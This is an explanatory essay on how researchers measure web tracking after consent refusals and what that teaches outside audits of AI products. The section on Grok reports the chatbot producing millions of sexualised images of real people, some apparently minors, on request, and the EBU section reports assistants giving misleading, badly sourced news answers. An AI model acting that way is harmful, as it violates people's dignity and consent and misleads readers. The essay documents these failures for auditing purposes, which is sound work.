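# What Outside Measurement of Web Tracking Teaches Third-Party AI Auditing

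## Web tracking, consent law and what an outside audit is

Web tracking is the collection of data about what people do online, mostly by advertising and analytics companies they have never knowingly dealt with. European law forbids much of it unless the visitor agrees first, and California law forbids part of it once the visitor objects. For more than a decade, academics, campaigners and journalists have loaded websites in automated browsers, recorded what the sites did and published the results, without asking the sites' owners for permission. People who want to test AI products without help from the companies that sell them are now in a similar position.

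### How a company follows a browser from site to site

A web page rarely comes from one computer. Suppose a visitor opens news.com. Its server returns the text of the page and a list of other items for the browser to fetch, such as photographs, advertisements and small programs called scripts. Some of those items are stored on other companies' computers. The browser fetches them without asking the visitor, because it treats an advertisement from tracker.com as part of the page. Researchers call news.com the first party, since the visitor chose to go there, and tracker.com a third party.

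Every fetch sends tracker.com a message that normally names the site the visitor is on. With its reply, tracker.com can send a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser stores under tracker.com's name. A tracking cookie contains a number unique to that browser. When the same visitor later opens sports.com, which also carries something from tracker.com, the browser fetches it and sends the stored number along. Tracker.com now has two records with the same number, one from a news site and one from a sports site, even though the two sites have shared no data with each other. It gets another record whenever the visitor opens a further site that carries its code.

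Tracking doesn't require a person's name, so the advertising industry has tended to describe it as anonymous. Narayanan and Reisman (2017) reject that description in *The Princeton Web Transparency and Accountability Project*, because the purpose of tracking is to link one visit to another, and nobody could do that with anonymous data. They prefer "pseudonymous", since a company can recognize the same person across visits even if it doesn't know who that person is, and this is enough to choose an advertisement or a price.

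Hardly any of this is visible on the screen. Visitors can see a Facebook Like button, but a script displays nothing, and the traditional tracking pixel is an image one dot wide and one dot high. Site owners may know no more than their visitors, because a third party on the page can bring in others. Narayanan and Reisman recount that when journalists asked websites about a tracking technique researchers had found on their pages in 2014, many replied that they had been entirely unaware of it.

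*SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research literature, reports that 92% of web pages have at least one third-party tracker. The kind of cookie described above no longer works in every browser. Safari has blocked third-party cookies by default since 2020. Firefox introduced separate storage for each site in 2021, so that tracker.com gets one number on news.com and an unrelated one on sports.com. In 2024, Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. Tracking companies have adapted. A script that news.com includes in its own page runs with news.com's privileges and can store a cookie under news.com's name, which the browser will not block. *SoK* reports that nearly 90% of websites now set tracking cookies of this sort, and that third-party scripts are responsible for 96% of them. Companies can then connect the separate numbers, for instance by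 adding an identifier to the links that a visitor clicks. Some companies don't store numbers at all and use fingerprinting instead, in which a script reads details such as the screen size and installed fonts and uses the combination as the identifier.

### Consent in Europe, objection in California

The main European rule is older than most of these techniques. It is Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which the EU amended in 2009. The rule covers "the storing of information, or the gaining of access to information already stored" on a user's device, and permits it only if the user "has given his or her consent" after receiving clear and comprehensive information. It does not use the word "cookie", and it applies regardless of whose name a cookie is stored under. It exempts storage whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication, and storage that is strictly necessary to provide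 an online service the user explicitly requested. The usual example of necessary storage is a cookie that remembers the contents of a shopping basket. Cookies that feed an advertising profile still need consent, because the visitor did not request the profile.

The tense of "has given" matters to anyone who tests websites, because it means consent must come before storage. If the browser stores a tracking cookie while the visitor is still reading the cookie notice, a later click on "accept" does not make the earlier storage lawful.

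The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, has applied since 2018 and defines what counts as consent. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, is one of the public bodies that enforce privacy law in the member states, and it summarises the standard in *Conditions for Valid Consent*. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must express it through a clear statement or a clear affirmative act, and the organisation in charge of the data must be able to demonstrate all this. The legal commentary *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)* notes, citing the regulation's preamble, that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled against a pre-ticked box in *Planet49* (2019). France's authority, the CNIL, has added that the first layer of the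 notice must give visitors a way to refuse, rather than placing it behind a "settings" button.

Because of these rules, websites show consent banners, which are notices that ask visitors to accept or refuse tracking. Many websites get their banner from a consent management platform (CMP), a company that supplies them ready-made. A banner is little evidence that the website complies, because it records only what the visitor was asked, and the law covers what the website then stores.

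The European rule may soon become narrower. On 21 October 2026, the member states' governments agreed a position on a package of amendments, which they announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) reports that the governments would drop the consent requirement for some purposes, including measuring a site's audience and keeping the user's device secure. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its own position, so Article 5(3) is unchanged for now.

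The United States has only a few narrow federal privacy laws, and the states have written their own, of which California's is the best known. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a business may sell or share an adult's personal information until that person tells it to stop. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *What Is OOPS And How Does A Business Respond?* explains what the two verbs mean in the law. Selling means making the information available to a third party for money or anything else of value. Sharing means making it available for advertising based on a person's activity across different sites and services, whether or not anyone pays. A site that lets an advertising company's tracker run on its pages may therefore be "sharing" even if it earns nothing from the data.

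Californians can opt out of the sale or sharing of their personal information in two ways. They can follow the "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information" link on each website, which soon becomes tedious, or they can switch on Global Privacy Control (GPC), a signal that the browser automatically sends to every site. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo offer GPC, and other browsers can add it through extensions. The California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* (2024) states that covered businesses must honour the signal as a valid request. The duty applies to the browser or device, to any pseudonymous profile attached to it and, if the visitor has logged in, to the whole account. The signal also overrides an earlier setting that allowed the sale, although the business may tell the visitor about the conflict and ask which choice to follow.

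California is tightening these rules while Europe considers loosening its own. On 4 December 2026 the state's privacy agency, now called CalPrivacy (2026), proposed regulations that would name GPC explicitly and require businesses to honour an opt-out before they load trackers used for selling or sharing data. Businesses must currently comply with an opt-out "as soon as feasibly possible", and within 15 business days at most. The proposal is open for comment until 20 January 2027 and is not yet law. Another California statute will require browser makers to build in a privacy setting from 2027, according to North Country Now's *New browser privacy settings are coming in 2027. Will websites listen?* (2026). The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse the internet* (2025) also covers this statute.

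Lawyers call the European arrangement opt-in and the Californian one opt-out, although California also requires affirmative permission before a business sells the data of anyone it knows to be under 16. The difference determines what a tester has to do. If a website sets an advertising cookie as soon as its front page loads, before a visitor in Paris has clicked anything, that is already a suspected violation, meaning recorded behaviour that appears to break a rule but on which no regulator or court has ruled. The same behaviour is ordinary business when the visitor is an adult in Los Angeles, so a tester there has to object first, for instance by sending GPC, and then find out whether the selling or sharing continues, which is harder to establish than the presence of a cookie.

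### The people who measure from outside

Most of the published measurement comes from universities. Vekaria and colleagues count 108 measurement studies in the seven conferences and journals they searched. Campaign groups joined early. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights organisation, built Panopticlick, a web page that showed visitors how easily a company could recognise their browser by its fingerprint. Journalists at The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, made Blacklight, a tool that lets anyone scan a website for trackers. The search and browser company DuckDuckGo publishes its own data on trackers as Tracker Radar. Vendors of compliance services also take part. The article in North Country Now comes from one of them, Clym, and reports tests in which many websites ignored visitors' privacy choices. That may well be right, but Clym has a commercial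 interest in the finding.

The project that did most to turn scattered studies into regular observation began at Princeton University in 2013. Its founders found more than twenty earlier studies that had used automated browsers, and saw that many of the teams had spent much of their time building similar tools and running into the same obstacles. Englehardt, Eubank and colleagues (2014) reviewed 32 such studies in *Web Privacy Measurement* and complained that the results were hard to compare and sometimes contradictory. In response, the group built OpenWPM, a free crawler that drives a browser through many websites and records what each one does. From 2016 the Princeton researchers used it for a monthly census of one million sites. They found more than 80,000 third parties that might be tracking users, but only about 120 of these appeared on more than 1% of sites. Six companies had trackers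 on more than 10% of sites.

The census was repeated to keep up pressure on companies. Narayanan and Reisman write that when a typical study exposes a dubious practice, the companies concerned drop it for a while, but the press moves on and the practice returns a month later. Their best example of such pressure predates the census. In 2014, with colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium, the group looked for canvas fingerprinting, in which a script draws an invisible image and reads it back dot by dot. Different devices render the same image slightly differently, which can help tell them apart. Other researchers had first described the technique in 2012, and by early 2014 it was running on more than 5% of the 100,000 sites in the study. After the press reported the findings, AddThis, a large third party, stopped using it.

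Narayanan and Reisman conclude, to their own surprise, that measuring tracking is enough to improve privacy. This conclusion perhaps calls for caution, because they are judging the influence of their own project, and AddThis was a single company under heavy public attention. Still, the researchers had no special access, and a widespread practice that many site owners had not known about became public, after which a major user dropped it.

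### Outside and invited audits of AI

Englehardt and colleagues described the website under test as a black box. The experimenter controls some of its inputs, observes its outputs, and tries to work out how the two are related. They were thinking of sites that use machine learning to personalise news, prices or advertisements, but the description largely fits a chatbot too. A person with black-box access to an AI system can send it inputs and see its outputs, but cannot see its internals.

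A deployed AI system is an AI product as the public uses it. It includes the model (the trained program that generates the answers), the filters that block some requests, the standing instructions the company gives the model without showing users, and the interface. Two products built on the same model can behave quite differently, so testing the model alone may not show how the product behaves for customers.

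An outside audit is a test by someone independent who has only the access of an ordinary user or customer. Examples include a restaurant critic who books under another name and pays the bill, and a reporter who questions a chatbot through a normal subscription. In an invited audit, the tester is also independent, but the company grants special access, as when a firm opens its books to an accountant or an AI company lends an unreleased model to an outside laboratory.

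Legal terms for audits are different and less tidy. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) follows two recent laws on online platforms in distinguishing internal audits, which a company performs on itself, from external ones, and warns that the line between them is becoming hard to draw. It also discusses a case that fits neither definition above. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, "vetted researchers" can obtain data from very large platforms through a regulator's request. These researchers see more than a customer does, but their access comes from the law, and the company cannot simply refuse.

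The web researchers were outside auditors in the strict sense, but they had the advantage of controlling the computer that ran the browser, so they could see the cookies and the messages to third parties that passed through it. When the Princeton group examined sites that used Optimizely, a service for testing different versions of a page, they could read the experiments, including rival headlines, in code that the sites sent to every visitor. A chatbot, by contrast, runs on the company's servers and returns an answer. European tracking law also gave the researchers a rule that a single recorded event, a cookie set before the visitor clicks, can appear to break. It is unclear whether rules for AI products offer anything as convenient. These differences may limit which lessons from web tracking apply to AI systems.

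## How a crawler records tracking after a refusal

When a visitor clicks "reject" on a consent banner, the banner disappears, but the visitor doesn't learn whether the tracking stopped. To find out, a tester has to compare what the browser stored and sent before the click with what it stored and sent afterwards. A person could do this by hand for a few sites, using the browser's built-in developer tools. A crawler repeats the comparison thousands of times, and much of the difficulty is in automating steps a person would barely notice, such as finding the button.

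### One crawl, step by step

The tester first needs a list of sites. Many studies use Tranco, a public ranking that combines several popularity lists over a month, or the Chrome User Experience Report, which Google compiles from Chrome users who agree to share their browsing data. Such lists include addresses that nobody visits on purpose. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026) tried to load 3,000 Tranco entries, and 939 failed, many apparently because they belonged to internet infrastructure and advertising companies. They later found that 157 of the failures probably occurred because their crawler didn't try adding "www." or falling back to an unencrypted connection.

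For each site, the crawler opens a browser with no cookies, history or saved files. A record of an earlier choice could stop the consent banner from appearing, and an old tracking cookie could be mistaken for one set during the new visit. *RegTrack* (2026), a study of how tracking differs around the world, runs every visit in a new container, an isolated software environment that holds nothing from the previous visit.

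The crawler then loads the page and waits, because some trackers arrive late. Clarke and Mehrnezhad allow 60 seconds. Other crawlers also scroll to the bottom, since some pages load items only when the visitor gets near them. Meanwhile the crawler keeps three logs:

- **Requests:** every address the browser contacted, and what it sent there.
- **Cookies:** the name, value, owner and expiry date of each one.
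- **Script calls:** which script used which browser function, for instance to draw the invisible image that canvas fingerprinting needs.

The browser doesn't normally report which script made a call, so Englehardt and Narayanan (2016), in *Online Tracking*, trigger a harmless error at the moment of the call and read the script's name from the browser's error report.

The crawler next has to find the cookie banner, and websites build banners in so many ways that no single rule finds them all. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, start with page elements that match a list volunteers maintain for ad blockers, and add any element that sits on top of the rest of the page. They keep the candidates that use the word "cookie" in a sentence with a verb, which rules out a bare "cookie policy" link in the footer. A text classifier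 trained on 2,353 examples then sorts the clickable items into accept, reject, close, save, settings and other. If the crawler clicks a supposed "reject" button and the banner stays on the screen, the researchers treat the classifier's label as wrong.

Simpler crawlers search the buttons for keywords, but a search for "accept" also finds "NOT accept". This mistake affected 13 of 444 sites in tests of BannerClick, an earlier tool. Clarke and Mehrnezhad built on BannerClick and added a filter for qualifying words such as "only" and "without". Their crawler identified a reject button on 718 sites and clicked it on 602.

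After clicking to refuse, the crawler reloads the page, because a refusal cannot undo scripts that have already run. *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (Tang, Bui and Shin, 2025) points out that the documentation for OneTrust and Cookiebot, two widely used CMPs, warns developers that a refusal may take effect only after a reload. Without the reload, a tester might blame the site for scripts that started before the visitor refused. The crawler may then open a few more pages on the same site, because the front page doesn't always load all of the site's trackers. Many studies also make a separate clean visit in which the crawler accepts, to learn what the banner controls. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026), a study of advertising features that Google had added to Chrome, uses this design.

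### The log of an invented site

Suppose the crawler visits news.com, which carries code from tracker.com and from a second advertising company, adverts.com. It uses Chrome, which still accepts third-party cookies by default. The logs might look like this:

| Entry | Before any click | After "reject" and a reload | After "accept" and a reload, in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie "lang" from news.com, lasts a year | "en" | "en" | "en" |
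| Cookie "choice" from news.com, lasts six months | absent | "refused" | "accepted" |
| Cookie "uid" from tracker.com, lasts 13 months | 12-character code, stored | same code, sent to tracker.com | new code, sent to tracker.com |
| Cookie "adid" from adverts.com, lasts a year | absent | absent | 16-character code, stored |
| Requests to tracker.com | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Requests to adverts.com | 0 | 0 | 17 |

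The banner keeps adverts.com off the page until the visitor accepts, but it doesn't block tracker.com, which set a cookie before the visitor had chosen anything. In Europe, that alone is a suspected violation. After the visitor refused, the browser sent the same code back to tracker.com, so the company could still recognise the visitor.

Tang and colleagues log the cookies that the browser sends to servers, because a stored cookie may be unused. A site can honour a refusal by blocking tracker.com's scripts and still leave the old cookie in the browser. A tester who checked only the browser's storage would count that cookie against the site.

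Real sites show a similar pattern on average. Clarke and Mehrnezhad recorded 43.4 requests to trackers per site before any choice, 218.5 after accepting and 44.5 after rejecting. Rejecting therefore prevented most of the extra tracking that accepting would have added, but did little about the trackers that had already loaded with the page. The three averages come from somewhat different sets of sites, because the crawler could not click every button.

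Clarke and Mehrnezhad also report that 62% of the sites where the crawler refused tracking made more tracker requests after the refusal than before it. Some of these increases may be due to chance, because two visits to the same page rarely produce identical logs. *RegTrack* visits each site ten times because the number of outside domains it records settles only after about five visits. But chance alone should produce about as many decreases as increases, and they found 375 increases and 109 decreases. The increase is probably real, but it may be small, since the median rose only from 16 requests to 18.

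In California the refusal can be a GPC signal, which the browser sends from the start, so there may be no click to compare against and the tester has to compare whole crawls. For *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 sites from Californian addresses four times in late 2025. They made no objection in the first crawl, and in the others they opted out by GPC, through the sites' CMPs, and by inserting the codes the advertising industry uses to pass on a visitor's choice. Depending on the method, between 54% and 60% of the sites they compared loaded fewer items from advertising companies after an opt-out, but almost none stopped loading them altogether. Continued loading alone doesn't prove that anyone sold or shared data, because Californian law lets a site keep passing data to a company that works for it under a restrictive contract, and those contracts are private.

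### Which cookies count as tracking

A person can guess which cookies in the invented log identify the visitor, but software needs a rule. Englehardt and Narayanan set out one with four conditions. The cookie must last more than 90 days. Its value must be between 8 and 100 characters long and must stay the same throughout the measurement. A second machine making the same visits at the same time must receive a value that is less than 66% similar, by a standard measure of text overlap.

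On news.com, the "lang" cookie fails because its value, "en", is too short to identify a visitor and would be the same on both machines. The "choice" cookie also fails because every visitor who refuses gets the value "refused". The "uid" cookie passes because it lasts 13 months and each machine receives a different value, such as 7f3a91c0e4b2 on the first and c08d5512fa9e on the second.

This rule finds codes that could identify a browser, but it doesn't show what they are for. A cookie that keeps a customer logged in for six months may pass all four tests, and European law allows it if the customer asked for that service. Bouhoula and colleagues therefore use a purpose classifier, a program that estimates what each cookie does. Bollinger and colleagues had trained it on cookies from sites whose CMPs publish a label for every cookie. Its inputs include the cookie's name and expiry date, how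 random the value looks, and how much the value changes when the site updates it. Bouhoula and colleagues retrained it to separate analytics and advertising cookies from all others. They count a site as tracking only if the classifier flags at least two cookies, accepting that they will miss some real cases so that they wrongly accuse fewer sites. They would therefore not count news.com, which set only one "uid" cookie after the refusal.

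Tang and colleagues mostly take each cookie's purpose from the site's own declaration instead of guessing it. OneTrust and Cookiebot banners come with a list that assigns the site's cookies to categories such as "necessary" and "targeting". If the crawler rejects the targeting category and the browser then sends a cookie listed under it, the site has contradicted its declaration. The method depends on the list being complete, so they count unlisted cookies separately, as undeclared.

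To identify tracking requests, most crawlers use ad blockers' lists, chiefly EasyList and EasyPrivacy. Englehardt and Narayanan warn that these lists miss many trackers, especially new ones.

### OpenWPM and the million-site crawl

Much of this technology is older than the GDPR. Researchers were controlling their browsers with Selenium, a program that web developers use to test their own sites. Englehardt and Narayanan found that on other people's sites it got through at most about 800 pages before freezing or crashing. OpenWPM, the Princeton crawler, keeps a crawl going by running each browser as a separate process, saving its state when it fails, and restarting it.

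Englehardt and Narayanan also chose a full copy of Firefox. Some earlier studies had used PhantomJS, a stripped-down browser that runs faster. When they compared the two browsers on 100 popular sites, PhantomJS loaded about 30% fewer HTML files, in large part because many sites didn't serve it advertisements. The study needed those advertisements to measure advertising trackers.

In January 2016, OpenWPM tried to visit the front pages of the million most popular sites. It reached 917,261 and recorded more than 90 million requests. The crawl took 14 days, with 20 browsers running in parallel on a type of rented machine that cost about $300 a month. By then, seven published studies had used the software.

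The crawler didn't scroll, click or open a second page on any site. When Englehardt and Narayanan added four more pages on each of 10,000 sites, the average number of third parties per site rose from 22 to 34, so front pages alone give a low estimate. The crawler also never refused tracking, so the study measured how much tracking there was but not whether refusing would have changed it.

### Three tests of the refusal

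*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) used a standard from IAB Europe, an advertising trade body. Under this standard, the banner stores the visitor's choice as a short coded text called a consent string, which advertisers on the page can request. The researchers' crawler, Cookinspect, posed as an advertiser and requested the string. In September 2019 it visited 22,949 sites, mostly under European countries' domains, and found 1,426 with banners of this kind. On 560 of them, chosen because the team could read the language, a person refused consent wherever possible while Cookinspect recorded what the banner had stored.

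The team found at least one suspected violation on 304 of the 560 sites, or 54%. Most of these sites had pre-selected options, which any visitor could see, and 38 offered no way to refuse. More disturbingly, 27 of the 508 sites where a refusal was possible stored a consent string that accepted all five of the framework's purposes after the person had refused them. The team did not count another 34 sites that stored consent to some of the purposes, because certain banners treat some purposes as not needing consent. A second person repeated the refusals on a selection of sites without knowing which ones had failed.

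Those 27 cases are hard to explain away. But a consent string only records the visitor's choice, so a site could record a refusal correctly and still load its trackers. Bouhoula and colleagues tested for this by examining the cookies. They extended the OpenWPM crawler and ran it from German addresses on about 97,000 sites popular in Europe, in eleven languages. Where the banner offered the options, the crawler tried accepting, refusing, closing the banner, saving the default settings and doing nothing, each in a separate step.

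Among the 16,231 sites with a reject button, 65.4% had analytics or advertising cookies after the crawler clicked it. Bouhoula and colleagues say only that these sites "likely" collect data despite the refusal, because their classifier estimates what each cookie is for. The share was higher among popular sites, at 70.1% for those ranked in their country's top thousand, compared with 57.2% for the least popular group. Of all the sites with a banner, 73.4% set such cookies before the crawler clicked anything. On many sites the reject button may have no connection to the trackers that load with the page, as on news.com.

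Matte and colleagues' figure of 27 sites in 508, about 5%, is far below Bouhoula and colleagues' 65.4%. To investigate the gap, Bouhoula and colleagues selected the sites in their own sample that used IAB Europe's framework and had a reject button, and found that 81.9% of them had analytics or advertising cookies after a refusal. They attribute the difference mainly to what each team measured, since Matte and colleagues read the stored choice and they read the cookies. The mix of sites had probably changed as well, because some CMPs may have left the framework in the meantime. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that banners usually record a refusal correctly but the rest of the page often sets these cookies anyway.

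Tang and colleagues tested whether tracking after a refusal depends on where the visitor is. Their system, ConsentChk, opens the banner's preference menu, rejects every category it can, reloads the page and checks that the banner has stored the choice. It then visits other pages on the site and logs the cookies that the browser sends. In October 2024 they examined 1,793 English-language sites with OneTrust or Cookiebot banners, of which 1,312 had preference menus that ConsentChk could analyse. They crawled the sites from Ireland, the United Kingdom, California, Michigan, Canada, South Africa, Singapore and Australia, and repeated the full set of crawls ten times.

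The share of sites that ignored at least one rejection ranged from 80.7% in Australia to 88.4% in California. These figures can't be compared directly with the 65.4% to show that websites had become worse, because Tang and colleagues pooled their ten rounds. They counted a site if a rejected cookie appeared in any round, and running more rounds finds more such sites. They also caution that a banner that doesn't do what it offers may not break the law. Michigan, for example, had no general privacy law requiring consent.

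Bouhoula and colleagues have a fairly mundane explanation for ignored rejections. A consent management platform (CMP) can block a tracker's script only if the site's developer has labelled the script with the right category and placed the CMP's own code ahead of it. When the researchers rejected "performance" cookies on scientificamerican.com, Google Analytics still set its cookies because nobody had put its scripts under the banner's control. They suspect "a combination of ignorance and malice", but a crawler records the same cookie in either case.

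### Why so many people could do this

These measurements didn't need much equipment. Bouhoula and colleagues ran their crawl on an ordinary desktop computer at 300 sites an hour, which would cover their whole list in about two weeks. Cookinspect took 11 seconds per site unattended, and between 30 and 40 when a person did the refusing. Tests take longer when they have to imitate a visitor more closely. Clarke and Mehrnezhad ran a real screen reader on every site to learn how banners work for blind visitors, and 3,000 sites took them more than 12 days.

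Later teams also usually built on existing tools. Bouhoula and colleagues added a banner detector to OpenWPM, and *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) extends their tool. Aziz and Wilson adapted a crawler that DuckDuckGo publishes. Matte and colleagues released Cookinspect so that data protection authorities could run it themselves. Patents and licences, however, restrict the sharing of parts of ConsentChk. Some tests need new tools. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2025), Li, Qiu and colleagues use language-model agents to find sign-up forms, which can be anywhere on a site, and a separate reasoning program to check the forms against GDPR requirements written as logical rules.

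The sites were public, so a second team that doubted a result could visit the same addresses in an ordinary browser, without an account or a contract, although the sites might have changed in the meantime.

The tracking companies could not easily hide the evidence, because tracker.com has to place its code on a machine to recognise it. When that machine belongs to a researcher, the researcher can copy the code, note the time and save the message that carried it. The crawler can't observe what tracker.com then does with the code on its own computers.

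## How outsiders measure a deployed AI system

Outside testers can see only the answers that most chatbots produce. Some researchers have collected answers that were already public. Others have submitted their own questions and graded the responses. A few AI products run partly on the user's computer, so a tester can record their outgoing messages much as a crawler does.

### Counting what Grok had already posted

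Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the time also owned the social network X. Anyone can mention Grok's X account in a post to ask a question or have a picture altered, and it replies in public. In December 2025, more and more users told it to undress people in photographs, mostly women and sometimes children. The requests multiplied after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images posted by the account in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December.

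Grok's replies were public, so researchers could study them without prompting Grok themselves. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the European non-profit AI Forensics, was the first study to do this. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users, all from the week between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image, and 95% were replies, nearly always to somebody else's post. Bouchaud used a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to record whether each image showed a person, that person's apparent gender and age, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. The model classified 53% of the images as showing minimal attire, and 81% of those showed women.

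It also classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, including people who were fully dressed. Bouchaud reviewed these images by hand and identified 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results. CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, 101 of them as likely to show children. From these counts, it estimated that Grok had posted 3,002,712 sexualised images over the 11 days, 23,338 of them likely to show children. The Times published a much lower total.

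| | Bouchaud | CCDH | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images classified | 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Anyone in a sexual pose or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or shown with sexual fluids | Women, in images that a model judged sexual |
| Share of images | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
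| Estimated total | None | 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

Most of the gap between CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised images and The Times's estimate of 1.8 million comes from whom each team counted. The Times looked only for images of women. CCDH's figure for women was almost two million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, which is within about 200,000 of The Times's estimate. The different dates explain little of the gap. CCDH's two extra days added about 200,000 images, which would account for at most a sixth of it, even if all of them were sexualised.

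The programs that classified the images may explain some of the remaining difference. The Times used one AI model to find women and a second to judge whether the image was sexual, and described its result as conservative. A realistic picture of a woman in an ordinary swimsuit met CCDH's definition but may not have been classified as sexual by the Times's second model.

None of these totals counts the real people undressed without their consent. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH did not examine the prompts, so its 3 million includes both altered photographs and images of people Grok invented.

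AI Forensics looked again two weeks later. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13 and 14 January, and suggests that X had installed some safeguards. X probably had, but it had also restricted image generation to paying subscribers on about 9 January, after several governments had begun investigating. Verified users made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. The people sending requests had therefore changed, and their requests may have changed too. A count of public images can't separate these effects from those of a change in the software. To do that, somebody would have had to send Grok the same requests before and after. AI Forensics also found that Grok's own website and app were still producing explicit images.

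### How much a sample of 20,000 can show

CCDH based its estimate of 23,000 images of children on a sample of about one in every 230 images. Although this is a small fraction, anyone can calculate how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance if the sample is random. The usual measure is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found in the sample and n is the sample's size. For a share of 0.5% in 20,000 images, the standard error is 0.05 percentage points.

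A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so here it runs from roughly 0.4% to 0.6%. If many teams each drew a random sample and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For 4.6 million images, the interval is roughly 18,500 to 27,500. The percentages would be nearly the same if Grok had posted ten times as many images, because precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of images.

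CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is therefore more exact than the sample can support, although its scale is about right if the images were labelled correctly. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* repeats the group's claim that Grok made one such image every 41 seconds. Allowing for sampling error, the range is one every 35 to 51 seconds. The estimate for all sexualised images has a much smaller relative error, at 3 million plus or minus about 30,000.

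These margins account only for sampling error, not for mislabelled images. Mislabelling matters most when the thing being counted is rare. A classifier that wrongly flags one innocent image in 200 would produce about 100 false cases in a sample of 20,000, roughly equal to CCDH's entire count of 101 sexualised images of children. CCDH used manual review as well as software to confirm the cases that appeared to involve under-18s, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*. Reviewing flagged images removes false alarms but doesn't recover images the software missed, so the true number in the sample may be higher than 101.

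Bouchaud checked the Gemini model's work on 100 images and reports that this check confirmed the shares. A share of about half, measured on 100 images, has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way, so the check could reveal a badly wrong classifier but not a slightly wrong one. Bouchaud says the 20,000 images were collected without filtering by content but does not call them a random sample, and explicitly declines to generalise beyond them.

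### Asking questions and grading the answers

Most chatbots answer in private, so a tester normally has to supply the questions, and the result depends on which ones the tester chooses. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a large test of this kind by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. It covered the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with default settings, since most people probably use them that way.

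The organisers took 30 questions from real audience searches, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not try to pick ones the assistants would get wrong. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part. Most translated the questions, and Finland's Yle used two languages, which made 23 sets. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, staff put each question to each of the four assistants in a new conversation, so that no earlier exchange could influence the answer. This should have produced 2,760 answers, but refusals, technical failures and a few absent graders reduced the total to 2,709.

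The 271 journalists who graded the answers did not know which assistant had written each one. They assessed whether an answer was accurate, was properly sourced, separated opinion from fact, attributed opinions to a broadcaster that it had not expressed, and gave enough context. They recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues for each criterion. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Each broadcaster's project team then checked that the evidence supported every significant issue.

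The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. They included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no source. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

That ranking depends heavily on sourcing, where 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant issue. The EBU also published the raw counts, and Gemini did best on the separate question of factual accuracy. The journalists found significant errors in 94 of its 675 answers (14%), compared with 135 of 678 (20%) for ChatGPT, although Gemini had the most answers with seriously inaccurate quotations. Anyone who used the 76% figure to choose the assistant with the fewest factual errors would have wrongly ruled out Gemini.

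The test also differed from ordinary use. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how the assistants handled their journalism. This instruction may have given the assistants more chances to cite something wrongly. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites also lifted the blocks during the test, which probably helped the assistants.

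The journalists were judging how AI products treated their own employers' work, and the EBU is campaigning for publishers to have more control over that work. Hiding the assistants' names prevents a grader from favouring one of them, but not from being strict with all four. Results varied between broadcasters, and DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found significant issues in 53% of its answers. But one set of questions yields at most 120 answers, which gives a share near 45% a margin of error of about nine points either way, so DW's result could be chance.

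By the time the study appeared in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the model behind free ChatGPT. The BBC had tested the same four assistants for an earlier report, and the share of answers with significant issues in the BBC's tests fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still reported the 2025 figures.

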